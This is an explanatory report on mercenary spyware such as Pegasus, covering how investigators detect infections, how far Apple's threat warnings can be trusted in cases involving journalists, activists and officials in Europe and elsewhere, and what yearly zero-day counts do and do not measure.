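Amnesty released its indicators together with the Mobile Verification Toolkit so that others could repeat the search. An investigator usually starts with a backup of the phone, which the toolkit decrypts. It then extracts records from the messages, browsing history, data usage and system logs, arranges them in one timeline and marks every entry that matches a list of indicators. It can't detect spyware whose traces aren't on the list, so someone still has to study the timeline for odd sequences, which is how Amnesty first noticed "bh".

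### Recognising spyware servers

The other way to find an attack is to start with the attackers' servers. Before a phone and a server exchange encrypted data, they select an encryption method. Servers differ in the methods they support, and NSO's supported a combination distinctive enough to serve as a fingerprint. In the summer of 2018 Amnesty scanned the internet for servers with this fingerprint, and it later published more than 600 domain names tied to NSO. NSO had reused two domains that Citizen Lab had already identified, which made the link easier to prove.

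NSO shut down many of the servers soon after Amnesty and Citizen Lab published their findings, and about a month later it started a new network that was harder to examine. A validation server sent intended targets onward and showed everyone else a harmless website. Each attempt also had its own web address that worked only briefly, so a researcher who found the link later would get nothing.

The new design also had regularities. Amnesty developed another fingerprint from the servers in the Moroccan attacks and used it to find 201 domains. It found about 500 more through later scans and similarities in how NSO had registered and named them.

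The one-off addresses allowed a rough count of attacks. Some network operators record which internet addresses their users look up and share these records with data companies. For 23 of the domains, these records contained 1,748 separate attack addresses. Amnesty counts each as an attempted infection and estimates that customers may have used Pegasus in thousands of attacks over three years. The count of 1,748 doesn't show how many attempts succeeded. It covers only networks that share their records, and it doesn't include the Moroccan attacks.

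Scanning can also lead investigators to a victim. In The Record's interview *The Citizen Lab's director dissects spyware and the 'proliferating' market for it*, Ron Deibert discusses Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in exile. Deibert's colleague Bill Marczak detected Abdulaziz's Pegasus infection by watching the spyware's network. In Eltantawy's case, Citizen Lab sent test traffic along his connection to identify the equipment that was redirecting him.

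By 2021 NSO was using Amazon's cloud for the early stages of some attacks. Many ordinary websites run on the same service, which makes scanning less effective and makes an address there a less durable indicator than a server used only by NSO. Amazon closed the accounts after Amnesty reported them.

### What Apple's warnings mean

Apple bases its warnings only on its own investigations and doesn't disclose what prompts them, because that could help attackers avoid detection. One likely source of evidence is iMessage, which Apple runs. Once Apple has identified an attacker's account, it could look for other users whom that account had contacted. Crash reports are another possible source, which would explain why Pegasus switched them off.

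Apple has sent threat notifications several times a year since 2021, to users in more than 150 countries in total. It is highly confident that someone individually targeted each recipient, but says it can never be certain. It doesn't name the attackers or the countries behind them. Amnesty International's *Apple threat notifications* (2024) explains that only a forensic analysis can confirm that the attack succeeded.

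Apple sends its warnings by email and iMessage and shows them on the user's account page. In 2026 it also began displaying them on the iPhone's Lock Screen and in Settings. Scammers can imitate these warnings, but a genuine one never asks the user to open a link or install anything, and the account page shows whether Apple sent it.

Apple sent a large wave of spyware warnings to users in 110 countries on 13 August 2026 (Kantra, 2026, *Apple warns iPhone users in 110 countries of spyware attacks*). The next wave began on 29 October and reached 99 countries, according to the notification text described in *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware* (Smalley, 2026). Some outlets have mixed up the two figures. TechSpot's *Apple is warning iPhone users in 110 countries about mercenary spyware* (2026) uses the August figure in its headline but is about the October wave, and its text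 also mentions 99 countries. No public figure exists for the number of people warned in either wave, so the "millions" in the headline of *Apple Sounds Mercenary Spyware Alarm For Millions Of iPhone Users* (Leong, 2026) has no basis.

It is hard to tell whether the August wave was unusually large. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab thought it was, and Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026) quotes him on the number and geographic spread of people who posted about their warnings. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *In apparent spike, Apple alerts wave of users to mercenary spyware* reports that iVerify and Access Now, a digital rights group, both had a surge in requests for help.

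But the number of countries had not risen much. MacRumors' *Apple Warns Users in 92 Countries About Mercenary Spyware Attacks* (2024) reported 92 in April 2024, and its *Apple Warns More Users About Mercenary Spyware Attacks* (2025) reported 100 a year later. Apple also made its warnings more visible in August, so some of the people who asked for help might have overlooked an email alone.

Several warnings to one person don't prove infection either. Ragıp Soylu, a journalist in Turkey, received his third warning of the year in October. Costin Raiu, a security researcher who verified several notifications from the October wave, had found no signs of compromise in the logs by early November.

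### From warning to finding: the Serbian cases

In August 2026 twelve people in Serbia contacted the SHARE Foundation after Apple had warned them. Citizen Lab then analyzed records from the phone of one of them, a member of the student protest movement. Investigators work quickly in such cases because a phone keeps overwriting old data while it is on. Access Now recommends collecting system files and logs while touching as little private content as possible. Investigators compare the dates of any traces they find with what the owner was doing at the time, and may ask another lab to test the result.

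Citizen Lab found strong indicators that Pegasus had infected the student's phone in December 2025 and January 2026. It couldn't exclude other infections, and it withheld the exact dates to protect the student's privacy. Apple's warning came more than half a year later, and Apple doesn't disclose whether it referred to this attack.

Citizen Lab believes Apple had fixed the flaw by iOS 18.4.1, released in April 2025. If so, the student's phone was running old software and the attackers used an n-day.

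News reports often give the total for this wave as 14 targets, but the evidence differs from person to person. SHARE Foundation's *Students and Opposition Politicians Targeted by Spyware* (2026) reports that Citizen Lab confirmed Pegasus on one of the twelve phones whose owners Apple had warned. The foundation advises the other eleven people to treat their phones as "presumed infected". That is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to keep using a phone, but it isn't a forensic result.

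The other two cases involved NoviSpy, a different program that somebody has to install by hand. One phone belonged to a student, and the police had taken it during questioning. The foundation examined the other phone after a television channel broadcast private messages from it.

The investigators didn't name the Pegasus operator, and CyberScoop's *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (2026) notes that they rarely can. NoviSpy had been easier to trace because the version Amnesty found in 2024 sent its data to an internet address belonging to Serbia's Security Information Agency, whereas Pegasus sends its data through a series of relays.

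Earlier attacks in Serbia left weaker evidence. In 2023 Apple warned two activists that they had been targeted, and several groups confirmed it. Up-to-date iPhones had stopped the attack, according to a news report quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSOs expose the targeting of Serbian pro-democracy activists with spyware*, so the warning was correct even though there was no infection. In February 2025 two investigative journalists received suspicious Viber messages. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) tied their links to a Pegasus domain with high confidence, which was enough to prove an attempt without any trace of spyware on the phones.

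By October 2026 the inquiry included two more people. Citizen Lab had forensic evidence for Đokić, the university rector, but only Apple's warning for Rade Bajić, who had investigated corruption as a prosecutor.

### What a clean result means

A clean result means that investigators found no traces they recognised in the surviving data. The phone may already have lost the evidence, or the spyware may leave traces that nobody has learned to recognise.

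In late 2019 or early 2020, Pegasus began deleting the names of its processes from the phone's data-usage record. That record keeps names and amounts of data in two linked tables, and Pegasus deleted only the names, which left traffic from a process without a name. Neither Citizen Lab nor Amnesty had ever seen this on a clean iPhone, so they could use it as an indicator of Pegasus. The phone of Khadija Ismayilova, an investigative journalist from Azerbaijan, had dozens of these unnamed entries.

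The implant itself is even harder to recover. Amnesty's evidence suggested that by 2021 Pegasus no longer survived an iPhone restart, so an investigator would have to get around Apple's restrictions and copy the program from memory while the phone was still running.

Sometimes Apple removes evidence by accident. An iPhone keeps a log of processes that delay its shutdown, and older versions of Pegasus left traces there. iVerify's *Key IOCs for Pegasus and Predator Spyware Cleaned With iOS 26 Update* explains that later versions cleared the log, which made an empty log suspicious. From September 2025, iOS 26 overwrote the log at every restart, so anyone who installed the update, as security advice recommends, could lose the record of an old infection. *With iOS 26.2 Release, Apple Reverses Course on Shutdown.log* (Frielingsdorf, 2026) reports that Apple reversed the change in iOS 26.2, but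 that newer versions of Pegasus and Predator don't leave these traces. Making a backup before updating preserves more of the evidence.

Apps that offer to scan a phone for spyware can access even less of its data than an investigator can, because they run in a sandbox like any other app. Access Now reports that the leading spyware companies test their products against popular detection tools before selling them. Android phones generally keep fewer useful records than iPhones, so the fact that most confirmed Pegasus infections in Amnesty's 2021 investigation were on iPhones doesn't mean iPhones are easier to infect.

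A clean result is more reassuring if the examination catches more infections. Suppose a phone has a 50% chance of being infected, and the examination finds 60% of infections and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance of infection to about 29%. If the examination finds 90% of infections, the chance falls to about 9%. Nobody knows the real detection rate, and it must vary between kinds of spyware. Deibert has no doubt that agencies such as the US National Security Agency have tools that Citizen Lab might never be able to detect. A clean result would be almost no evidence that a phone was free of such tools.

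### Who never gets examined

Most victims probably never have their phones examined. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple warns spyware targets via ‘threat notifications,’ offers these next steps*, Apple refers the people it warns to Access Now instead of its own engineers. Access Now's helpline serves civil society groups and human rights defenders, and Amnesty's lab serves similar people. A soldier, an official or a company engineer has to turn to an employer, a government agency or a commercial firm, any of which may keep the result private. This distorts statistics about who the victims are. People who never receive a warning have even less reason to ask for an examination.

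Investigators sometimes can't get a phone they want to examine. Saudi agents murdered the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, and many people close to him, including his fiancée, had Pegasus on their phones. She had given his devices to Turkish intelligence, and Deibert says Citizen Lab doesn't know what happened to them.

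## Ministers, lawmakers and diplomats whose phones were attacked

Officials should be harder to spy on than journalists and activists, because they have security staff and their governments run agencies that can examine a phone without outside help. They also have more to lose, because foreign governments want what they know. Their cases are therefore the closest public comparison for company staff and others whose employers try to protect them.

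The evidence behind a headline that an official was "hacked" can range from a forensic finding to an unexplained warning. The table gives the best public evidence for each main case.

| Who | Best public evidence | Time from attack to discovery | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| US State Department staff working on Uganda, 2021 | Infections reported in the press, no published analysis | Months | Apple |
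| Catalan politicians and people around them, mostly 2017–2020 | Forensic traces, some of infections and some of attempts | Up to several years | WhatsApp in a few cases, mostly Citizen Lab |
| Spain's prime minister and other ministers, 2021 | Infections confirmed by the government | About 11 months | A Spanish government laboratory |
| Finnish diplomats, announced in January 2022 | Infections confirmed by the foreign ministry | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
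| UK prime minister's office and Foreign Office, 2020–2021 | Suspected infections | Unknown | Citizen Lab |
| Stelios Kouloglou, member of the European Parliament, 2022–2023 | Infections confirmed by Citizen Lab | More than three and a half years | Apple, whose warnings he missed |
| German lawmakers and ministry staff, October 2026 | Warnings | Unknown | Apple |
| Thai politicians, November 2026 | Warnings | Unknown | Apple |

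### Diplomats posted abroad

In November 2021 Apple began warning people whom attackers might have targeted with FORCEDENTRY, NSO's exploit disguised as an animation. The recipients included State Department employees who worked in Uganda or on Ugandan affairs. Reuters reported in December that Pegasus had infected the iPhones of at least nine of them, and later reports put the number at 11. The public evidence consists of Apple's warnings and what unnamed sources told reporters.

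NSO had said that Pegasus couldn't be used on phones with American numbers. These State Department employees had iPhones registered to foreign numbers, so the block didn't protect them. Some had also opened their Apple accounts with state.gov email addresses, which made their employer easy to identify.

Apple could look for these victims because Citizen Lab had recovered FORCEDENTRY from a Saudi activist's phone earlier that year. By letting researchers examine the phone, the activist indirectly helped expose spying on American diplomats that, as far as anyone has said publicly, the US government's own monitoring hadn't caught.

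In March 2023 the White House said it had identified 50 US government personnel, in at least ten countries, as suspected or confirmed targets of commercial spyware. That figure includes suspected cases and may include failed attempts, though it is often repeated as a count of infections. The rise from 11 to 50 does not prove that attacks had become more common, because agencies had been searching for more cases in the meantime.

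Finland's foreign ministry announced in January 2022 that Pegasus had infected the phones of Finnish diplomats working abroad, without any action on their part. The ministry had investigated through the autumn and winter, and it said the spying had stopped. It didn't say how many diplomats were affected, who had attacked them or what had first raised suspicion.

The ministry added that the phones held only public information or information at the lowest level of classification. That limits the damage, although the ministry noted that even unclassified information and its source can be confidential between diplomats. Spyware can also record conversations through a phone's microphone, even if the phone holds no secret documents.

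### Catalonia and Madrid

In April 2022 Citizen Lab reported that 65 people connected with the Catalan independence movement had been targeted or infected with spyware. Attackers used Pegasus against 63 of them and Candiru's spyware against four, with two people targeted by both. The victims included every president of Catalonia since 2010, members of the European Parliament, lawyers and activists. Most of the attacks took place from 2017 to 2020, so some victims learned of them years later.

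The Candiru attacks targeted personal computers and required the victim to click a malicious link in an email. Some of the emails were disguised as public health advice about the coronavirus from a Spanish institution. Many of the Pegasus attacks were zero-click attacks on iPhones. Citizen Lab may have missed other victims because its tools worked best on iPhones, while about 80% of phones in Spain ran Android.

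Critics objected that Elies Campo, a co-author of the report, was also one of the targets. That is a fair complaint about independence, but Amnesty International examined a selection of the cases and reached the same results. Citizen Lab saw strong circumstantial evidence of a link to the Spanish government but didn't formally name the operator. Spain's intelligence service later acknowledged that it had spied, with court approval, on some of the targets, including the Catalan president Pere Aragonès.

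Two weeks after the report, the Spanish government announced that Pegasus had also infected the official phones of Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez, twice in May 2021, and the defence minister, Margarita Robles, in June. The attackers had copied about 2.7 gigabytes of data from Sánchez's phone and nine megabytes from Robles's. The government later said that the interior minister's phone had been infected too, and that an attempt to infect the agriculture minister's had failed.

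The laboratory that found the traces belonged to Spain's intelligence service, so this is one of the few cases in which a government is known to have discovered an infection itself. It found them about 11 months after the first attack, once the Catalan affair had made Pegasus a national scandal. The tools to find the spyware evidently existed, but routine checks on the prime minister's phone either hadn't taken place or had missed it. The government called the attack external but didn't say who was behind it.

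### The suspected infections in London

Citizen Lab disclosed in April 2022 that it had told the British government about several suspected Pegasus infections on official networks in 2020 and 2021. It associated the one at the prime minister's office with a Pegasus operator linked to the United Arab Emirates, and those at the Foreign Office with operators linked to the Emirates, India, Cyprus and Jordan.

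Citizen Lab made these findings by monitoring the spyware's network rather than examining phones, so it could identify the network an infected phone was connected to but not the phone's owner. According to The New Yorker, British security officials then tested several phones at Downing Street, including that of Boris Johnson, the prime minister at the time, and couldn't find the infected one. It could have belonged to a minister or a junior member of staff, which would have greatly affected what information was exposed.

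The Foreign Office cases are even vaguer because its staff work all over the world. Citizen Lab thought some of the infected devices might have been abroad and using foreign SIM cards, like the American devices in Uganda. All of the British cases are suspected infections, because nobody has publicly confirmed Pegasus on a particular phone.

### A member of the spyware inquiry

In March 2022, the European Parliament set up a committee, known as PEGA, to investigate Pegasus and similar products. Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek journalist turned politician, was a substitute member. Scott-Railton, Marczak and colleagues (2026), in *Espionage Against the European Parliament*, found with high confidence that Pegasus had infected his iPhone on or around 21 October 2022 and again on 6 and 7 March 2023.

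The evidence for the first infection comes from the phone's records. At 10:16, the phone looked up an unfamiliar email address through HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling household devices such as lights and locks. Two minutes later, a Pegasus process used mobile data. This sequence fits PWNYOURHOME, a zero-click exploit that first sent a specially made file to HomeKit and then malicious content to BlastDoor, the iMessage sandbox.

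Kouloglou was in a Greek hospital that day for an operation. Thanasis Koukakis, the journalist whose phone Predator had infected, visited him. The committee was preparing hearings and a visit to Greece and Cyprus, and its members were discussing the first draft of its report, mostly by text message and email. The operator could have used Pegasus to read those messages and listen to his conversations with Koukakis or the doctors. Citizen Lab can't tell what the operator took.

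The phone was running iOS 15.5 on both occasions. Apple probably fixed the BlastDoor flaw in iOS 16.1, which came out three days after the first infection, and it changed HomeKit in iOS 16.3.1 in February 2023. Updating promptly wouldn't have protected Kouloglou in October, but it probably would have by March if the attackers used the same exploit again, as Citizen Lab thinks likely.

Apple had also warned Kouloglou on 2 March 2023, more than four months after the first infection and four days before the second. It sent him two more warnings, in August 2023 and April 2024. He told Citizen Lab that he didn't recall any of them. He asked for an examination only in May 2026, nearly two years after leaving the Parliament and long after the committee had finished its work.

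Scott-Railton and colleagues found no sign that the Greek government was responsible for hacking Kouloglou or had ever used Pegasus, although Greece's own spyware scandal had made it an obvious suspect. The HomeKit address suggests that someone else was responsible, because it had also appeared in attacks on Russian- and Belarusian-speaking journalists and activists living in Europe, and Citizen Lab believes that each such address belonged to a single Pegasus customer. The infections were active in both Greece and Belgium, so the customer probably had a licence covering several EU countries. It is unknown whether the same customer was behind the March infection.

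Kouloglou is the first person publicly identified as a victim of Pegasus while serving on the committee, but other members of the Parliament had trouble before and after:

- **Diana Riba**, a Catalan member who became the committee's vice-chair, had devices infected with Pegasus in October 2019.
- **Jordi Solé**, another Catalan, had his phone infected with Pegasus in June 2020, shortly before he took his seat.
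- **Nikos Androulakis**, a Greek opposition politician, was a target of Predator.
- **Nathalie Loiseau**, who chaired the subcommittee on security and defence, said in February 2024 that Pegasus had infected her phone. The Parliament had asked members of the subcommittee to have their phones checked after traces of spyware turned up on two devices.
- **Elena Yoncheva**, a Bulgarian member, learned from the Parliament's IT service that somebody had targeted her device in October 2023.
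- **Daniel Freund**, a German member, announced in May 2024 that he had been a target of Candiru's spyware.

Citizen Lab confirmed the infections of Riba and Solé, while Loiseau's rests on her own public statement. For the other three, public evidence shows targeting but not infection. The Parliament's technicians alerted Yoncheva, which is some evidence that institutions can catch spyware themselves. A spokesperson told WIRED that screening is available to all members and that the Parliament has recently expanded its protections. But it is voluntary, and Kouloglou's case suggests that too few people ask for it.

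Citizen Lab recommends that the Parliament publish how many devices it screens each year and how often it finds something. It also proposes that the Parliament let members have their account details passed to companies such as Apple, which would then tell its security staff whenever they warned a member. This would have helped with Kouloglou, who needed somebody else to notice the messages. Amnesty International USA was still waiting in July 2026 for the committee's own recommendations on spyware to be implemented, three years after they were adopted.

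### Germany, October 2026

The wave of Apple warnings that began on 29 October 2026 reached several members of the Bundestag and other public figures in Germany. Der Spiegel reported that the recipients included members of the delegation accompanying Chancellor Friedrich Merz to Asia, a group of lawmakers, ministry staff and journalists. Smalley (2026), in *Several German lawmakers and foreign policy staff received Apple warnings on spyware*, reported that Franziska Brantner, co-leader of the Green Party, had come forward as a recipient.

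The attacks on the delegation could have come well before the trip. Merz was travelling from Monday to Friday, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *Asien-Reise von Merz* (2026), which puts the first warnings on the fourth day. But Apple sent the same wave of warnings to users in 99 countries, and it often sends them months after an attack. People who join a chancellor's delegation also tend to work on foreign policy, which would make them targets whether or not they travelled.

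Hannah Neumann, a German member of the European Parliament who served on the PEGA committee, told Smalley that earlier waves had reached perhaps one such person at a time. She concluded that somebody had spied on Germany's political elite on a large scale. The unusual number of recipients needs an explanation, but there may have been more than one attacker, because a single wave of warnings can cover attacks by several spyware customers. Apple also made its warnings more visible, which may explain part of the increase.

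The Federal Office for Information Security, known as the BSI, wrote to members of the Bundestag on 30 October, within a day of the first warnings. Accounts of its advice differ. According to Smalley, the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said that the letter told recipients to assume their phones were infected and replace them immediately. The guidance on the BSI's website is milder. As Constantin (2026), in *Apple warns German lawmakers their iPhones were targeted by spyware*, describes it, people should assume that their device "may have been compromised" and do the following:

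1. Decide whether to have the phone examined. Anyone who doesn't plan a forensic analysis should update the software at once.
2. Switch on Lockdown Mode and leave it on, including on any new phone.
3. Change the passcode and passwords, set up two-factor authentication and choose new PINs for Signal and WhatsApp.
4. If the risk seems high, consider getting a new phone, resetting every account used on the old one and changing the phone number.

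The exception for a forensic analysis makes sense because an update can destroy evidence. Changing the number also makes sense, because an attacker with a working zero-click exploit needs only a number or an account to try again, and can reach a new phone with the old number just as easily. Replacing the phone gets rid of any implant but doesn't recover what the implant has already sent.

This advice applies whether or not a phone was infected. The BSI said it didn't know whether the attackers had broken into the phones or only tried to, or why they had picked these people. Euronews' *German MPs and ministers warned iPhones have been targeted by spyware* (2026) reported that the attacker and the number of people affected were also unknown. The AfD, an opposition party, has since formally questioned the government about its findings and protective measures, according to the Bundestag's *Mutmaßliche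 Angriffe auf mobile Endgeräte von Abgeordneten* (2026). By early December, nobody had publicly confirmed an infection or named an attacker.

German officials suspect Russia of a separate phishing campaign through Signal, in which the attackers tried to trick people into giving up access. Bloomberg's *Germany Suspects Russia Behind Cyberattack on Top Officials* (2026) reported in April that the targets included two cabinet members, one of them the building minister, Verena Hubertz. The president of the Bundestag, Julia Klöckner, was apparently a victim too, according to heise online's *Signal phishing warning*. Phishing needs no exploit chain, so the suspicion of Russia in that case is weak evidence of who was behind the attacks Apple detected.

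Amberg (2026) reported in *Spyware-Verdacht über die Politik hinaus* that Apple had warned companies in Berlin as well as German politicians. The names of the companies and what the attackers wanted from them aren't public.

### Thailand, November 2026

Two weeks later, Apple met Thai officials after politicians there received its spyware warnings. Levytam (2026) reported in *Apple Meets With Thai Officials Over iPhone Spyware Alerts* that a minister said a warning doesn't necessarily mean an iPhone was compromised.

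This doesn't contradict the BSI's advice, because the BSI, like the SHARE Foundation in Serbia, was addressing people who can't find out whether their phone is infected. Treating a clean phone as infected costs a few hundred euros and takes an afternoon, whereas treating an infected phone as clean could expose a minister's conversations for months. The danger of the Thai wording is that a recipient takes it as reassurance and never has the phone checked. Citizen Lab had found Pegasus on the phones of at least 30 people in Thailand's democracy movement in 2022, some of whom sought help only because Apple had warned them.

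### Travel, work phones and relatives

Many of the officials were abroad, or had been travelling, when they were attacked or warned. The attacker did not need to be nearby, because PWNYOURHOME and FORCEDENTRY worked over the internet and an operator could have used either from another continent. A foreign posting changes who takes an interest in an official and, sometimes, which phone number the official uses. In Uganda, American diplomats were outside NSO's block because they used local numbers. Similarly, a licence that covers only certain countries could let an operator target someone once they arrive in one of them.

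Keeping work off personal phones, as is usually advised, limits what a single infection exposes, but official phones can be infected too, as they were in Spain. An official iPhone runs the same software as any other, so if it accepts messages from strangers, a zero-click iMessage exploit works on it just as well. Separating work and personal use also helps only if people stick to it, which is difficult when so much of the work happens in text messages, as on the PEGA committee.

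Attackers also target officials through the people around them. Citizen Lab found that two Catalan members of the European Parliament, Clara Ponsatí and the former Catalan president Carles Puigdemont, had been targeted through staff or relatives. The people targeted around Puigdemont included his wife, the head of his office and his lawyer. Elies Campo's parents, both doctors, were also targeted. A spouse's phone holds one side of many private conversations and is in the same room as the official in the evenings. A security department is unlikely to manage it, and the spouse may not know there is any reason to worry.

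### Who finds the spyware

In most of these cases, a company or a university laboratory noticed the attack first and then the government learned of it from them. Spain's laboratory and the European Parliament's technicians found attacks themselves, and Finland may have done so too. This record is awkward for institutions with their own security services, but it is partly because a ministry, unlike Apple or WhatsApp, sees only its own devices and has little reason to suspect any one of them.

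The public record probably exaggerates the pattern. Citizen Lab publishes what it finds, and people who receive Apple's warnings can talk about them. A government that finds spyware on a minister's phone has good reasons to say nothing, because by announcing it, the government would reveal a security lapse and let the attacker know that the operation has failed. The British public learned of the suspected infections at Downing Street from Citizen Lab, which had informed the government long before.

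## Counting mobile zero-days and what the counts miss

Google publishes the best-known yearly count of zero-days. Its total for 2025 was 90, of which 15 were in mobile operating systems. Such counts include a zero-day only if somebody noticed an attack, worked out which flaw it used and made that public, though journalists often cite them as a measure of how much hacking goes on. The counts can rise because attackers are more active or because investigators are finding more of the attacks.

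### What one entry stands for

Each entry in a zero-day count is a publicly known flaw, with evidence that attackers used it against real targets before the software's maker released a fix. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of 2025, applies this rule to all kinds of software, including Windows and office routers.

Zero-day counts measure flaws, so they don't show how many chains, campaigns or victims there were. One chain may use several flaws. A *campaign* is one attacker's operation against a set of targets, and several campaigns can use the same chain. Each campaign may have one victim or thousands.

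DarkSword, an exploit chain that attacked iPhones through web pages, used six flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) lists only three of them as zero-days, so the chain adds two to the 2025 count and one to the 2026 count. At least four attackers used it. One targeted people in Saudi Arabia, two customers of the Turkish spyware company PARS Defense used it in Turkey and Malaysia, and a suspected Russian espionage group planted it on Ukrainian websites.

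The other three flaws may also have been zero-days at some point, because parts of the code looked months older than the first attack Google saw, in November 2025. But without evidence of an earlier attack, they don't count as zero-days.

Some attacks add nothing to zero-day counts. In November 2026 the security company Sekoia described a campaign that attacked iPhones and Android phones through hacked websites. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026) reports that every flaw the campaign used already had a fix. In another case, Charrier and colleagues examined malicious images built to take over part of Samsung phones, but couldn't confirm that anyone had exploited the flaw before Samsung fixed it.

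| Case | Zero-days it adds | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| DarkSword, 2025–2026 | Three of its six flaws | At least four attackers, in four countries |
| The WhatsApp–Apple chain, 2025 | Two | WhatsApp notified fewer than 200 people |
| Sekoia's website campaign, 2026 | None | Unknown |
| Pegasus on the Serbian student's iPhone, 2025–2026 | None, if Apple had already fixed the flaw, as Citizen Lab believes | One confirmed infection |
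| Malicious images for Samsung phones, 2024–2025 | None confirmed | Unknown |

### Where the entries come from

Most entries depend on the software's maker disclosing that a flaw has been exploited. When Apple releases an update, it lists the flaws it has fixed and adds a sentence to those that attackers have already used. In September 2026 it fixed a flaw in CoreGraphics, the part of its software that draws images and documents. Apple wrote that the flaw "may have been exploited in an extremely sophisticated attack against specific targeted individuals", according to The Hacker News' *Apple Backports Fix for Exploited CoreGraphics Flaw to Older iPhones and iPads* (2026). In that sentence, Apple didn't identify the attacker or say how many people were targeted or whether they had to click on anything. On 26 October Apple extended the fix to older phones, which added no entry to the counts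 because the flaw was the same. An update for newer phones that day fixed hundreds of other flaws, none marked as exploited.

Google marks flaws in a similar way. Its September 2026 update for Pixel phones fixed 110 flaws, including a zero-click flaw in the modem that attackers had already used against chosen targets (Claessens, 2026, *Google corrige une faille zero-day activement exploitée sur les Pixel*).

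Outsiders can collect these notices into one list. Google Project Zero released its list as a public spreadsheet in May 2019, and Stone (2020) used it for the first of Google's yearly reviews. When the spreadsheet launched, Project Zero calculated an average of one newly discovered exploit every 17 days, though discoveries often came in clusters because a single exploit chain contained several. The spreadsheet also links to others' claims about who was behind an attack, with a warning that Project Zero doesn't vouch for them.

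Google Project Zero's *0day "In the Wild"* lists flaws that neither the public nor the maker knew about when somebody detected the attack. Google now uses a slightly different rule. If attackers use a flaw that Apple already knows about but hasn't yet fixed, it meets Google's current rule but not the list's.

### The yearly figures

The table combines Google's totals for all software with mobile figures from Charrier and colleagues. Most of the older totals come from TechRadar's *Google flags several major zero-day security threats* (2020), Digital Trends, Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) and TechRadar's *75 zero-day exploitations spotted by Google, governments increasingly responsible for attacks*.

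| Year | Total as first published | Later total | In mobile operating systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 | – | – |
| 2020 | 24 | 25 | – |
| 2021 | 58 | 69 | – |
| 2022 | 41 | About 60 or more | – |
| 2023 | 97 | 98, then 100 | 17 |
| 2024 | 75 | 78 | 9 |
| 2025 | 90 | – | 15 |

The later figure for 2022 is inferred from a statement by Charrier and colleagues that every total of the past five years lies between 60 and 100, so Google must have raised its original count of 41 considerably. It may have done so partly because it bought Mandiant, a security company that had counted 81 zero-days for 2021 to Google's 69. Comparing the first published totals for 2022 and 2023 therefore suggests a much steeper rise than the revised figures support.

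Mobile operating systems accounted for 17% of the zero-days counted in 2023, 12% in 2024 and 17% in 2025. Charrier and colleagues give three likely reasons for the drop and recovery: several chains in 2025 used three or more flaws, researchers recovered more complete chains than before, and attackers, especially spyware companies, found new ways around recent protections.

The first two reasons can raise the count without any more attacks. Suppose researchers find nine chains in one year and recover one flaw from each. The next year they find five chains and recover three flaws from each. The count rises from 9 to 15, although the number of chains has almost halved. Better protection can also raise the count, because an attacker who once needed two flaws may now need four.

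The mobile figure also appears to leave out some flaws that attackers used against phones. Google counts browser flaws separately, and an exploit chain that enters through Safari starts with one.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) gives figures for 2026 up to August. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, or about 88 in eight months, almost as many as in all of 2025. Over the same eight months, Google recorded 141 exploited flaws, including n-days, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

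Google's researchers think n-days account for most of that growth, possibly because attackers use AI to study a fix and work out how to exploit phones or servers that don't have it yet. They ruled out "a flood of new zero-days" (Greig 2026, *Google*). These figures cover all software, so phones may not have followed the same trend.

Another website, Zero Day Clock, shows 674 exploited flaws for those eight months, almost five times Google's number. It combines several catalogues and dates each flaw by when a catalogue first listed it. An old flaw first listed this year therefore counts towards 2026, even if the attacks happened long ago. Both totals are valid, but comparisons between years only make sense using figures from the same source.

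### What pushes the counts up or down

Investigators never examine most phones, which lowers every count. The main public investigators serve journalists and activists, so they are less likely to find a flaw that attackers use only against soldiers or company engineers. Journalists and activists are also frequent targets of commercial spyware, which raises the share of known zero-days that come from spyware companies.

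Android phones log less than iPhones do, which lowers Android's count relative to Apple's. SecurityWeek's *Google* gives the 2025 counts as 25 for Microsoft, 11 for Google and 8 for Apple. These numbers don't show whose products are safest, because many employers run software on Windows computers that monitors for intruders, and phones don't allow monitoring that deep. Charrier and colleagues think the 14 zero-days found in 2025 in routers and other equipment at the edge of office networks understate the real number, because most of that equipment can't run such software either.

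Attackers also destroy records. Two of the three implants that Google saw with DarkSword deleted the phone's crash logs.

Another reason Android's count is low is that attackers have less need for secret flaws when they can use known ones. In its review of 2022, Google found that known flaws (n-days) work much like zero-days on Android, because a fix can take a long time to reach the many phone makers and then their customers. Many attacks can therefore succeed even when the zero-day count is low.

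Zero-day counts depend on makers disclosing that attackers exploited a flaw, and not all makers do. Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, reported a record 58 zero-days for 2021, more than twice as many as in 2020. Google, quoted by Digital Trends, attributed the rise to better detection and disclosure rather than more attacks. Google also thought it highly likely that makers had fixed other exploited flaws in 2021 without disclosing the exploitation. When a maker starts marking which flaws were exploited, the count rises even if attackers do nothing new.

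Apple's notes are also incomplete. Apple listed the iMessage flaw behind the Graphite infections four months after fixing it, so counts based on the notes would have missed it until then. If Apple fixes a flaw but disputes that anyone exploited it, as with the iPhone crashes that iVerify reported in 2025, those counts will leave it out too.

Discovery may come years after the first attack. Google counts each flaw in the year it was disclosed, so a flaw from Operation Triangulation that became public in 2023 counts toward that year, even if attackers had used it since 2019. The delay also makes the newest total too low at first, because evidence may emerge later that attackers exploited a flaw before its maker fixed it as an ordinary bug. This is one reason Google keeps raising its old figures.

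The count also depends on how many people are looking for zero-days, and more investigators push it up over time. Project Zero once pointed out that if all defenders stopped trying to detect zero-days, it might appear that nobody was exploiting any. The effect is hard to measure, but it probably explains little of the fall from 69 zero-days in 2021 to the 41 first reported for 2022, because the number of organisations Google credited with discoveries fell only from 20 to 18.

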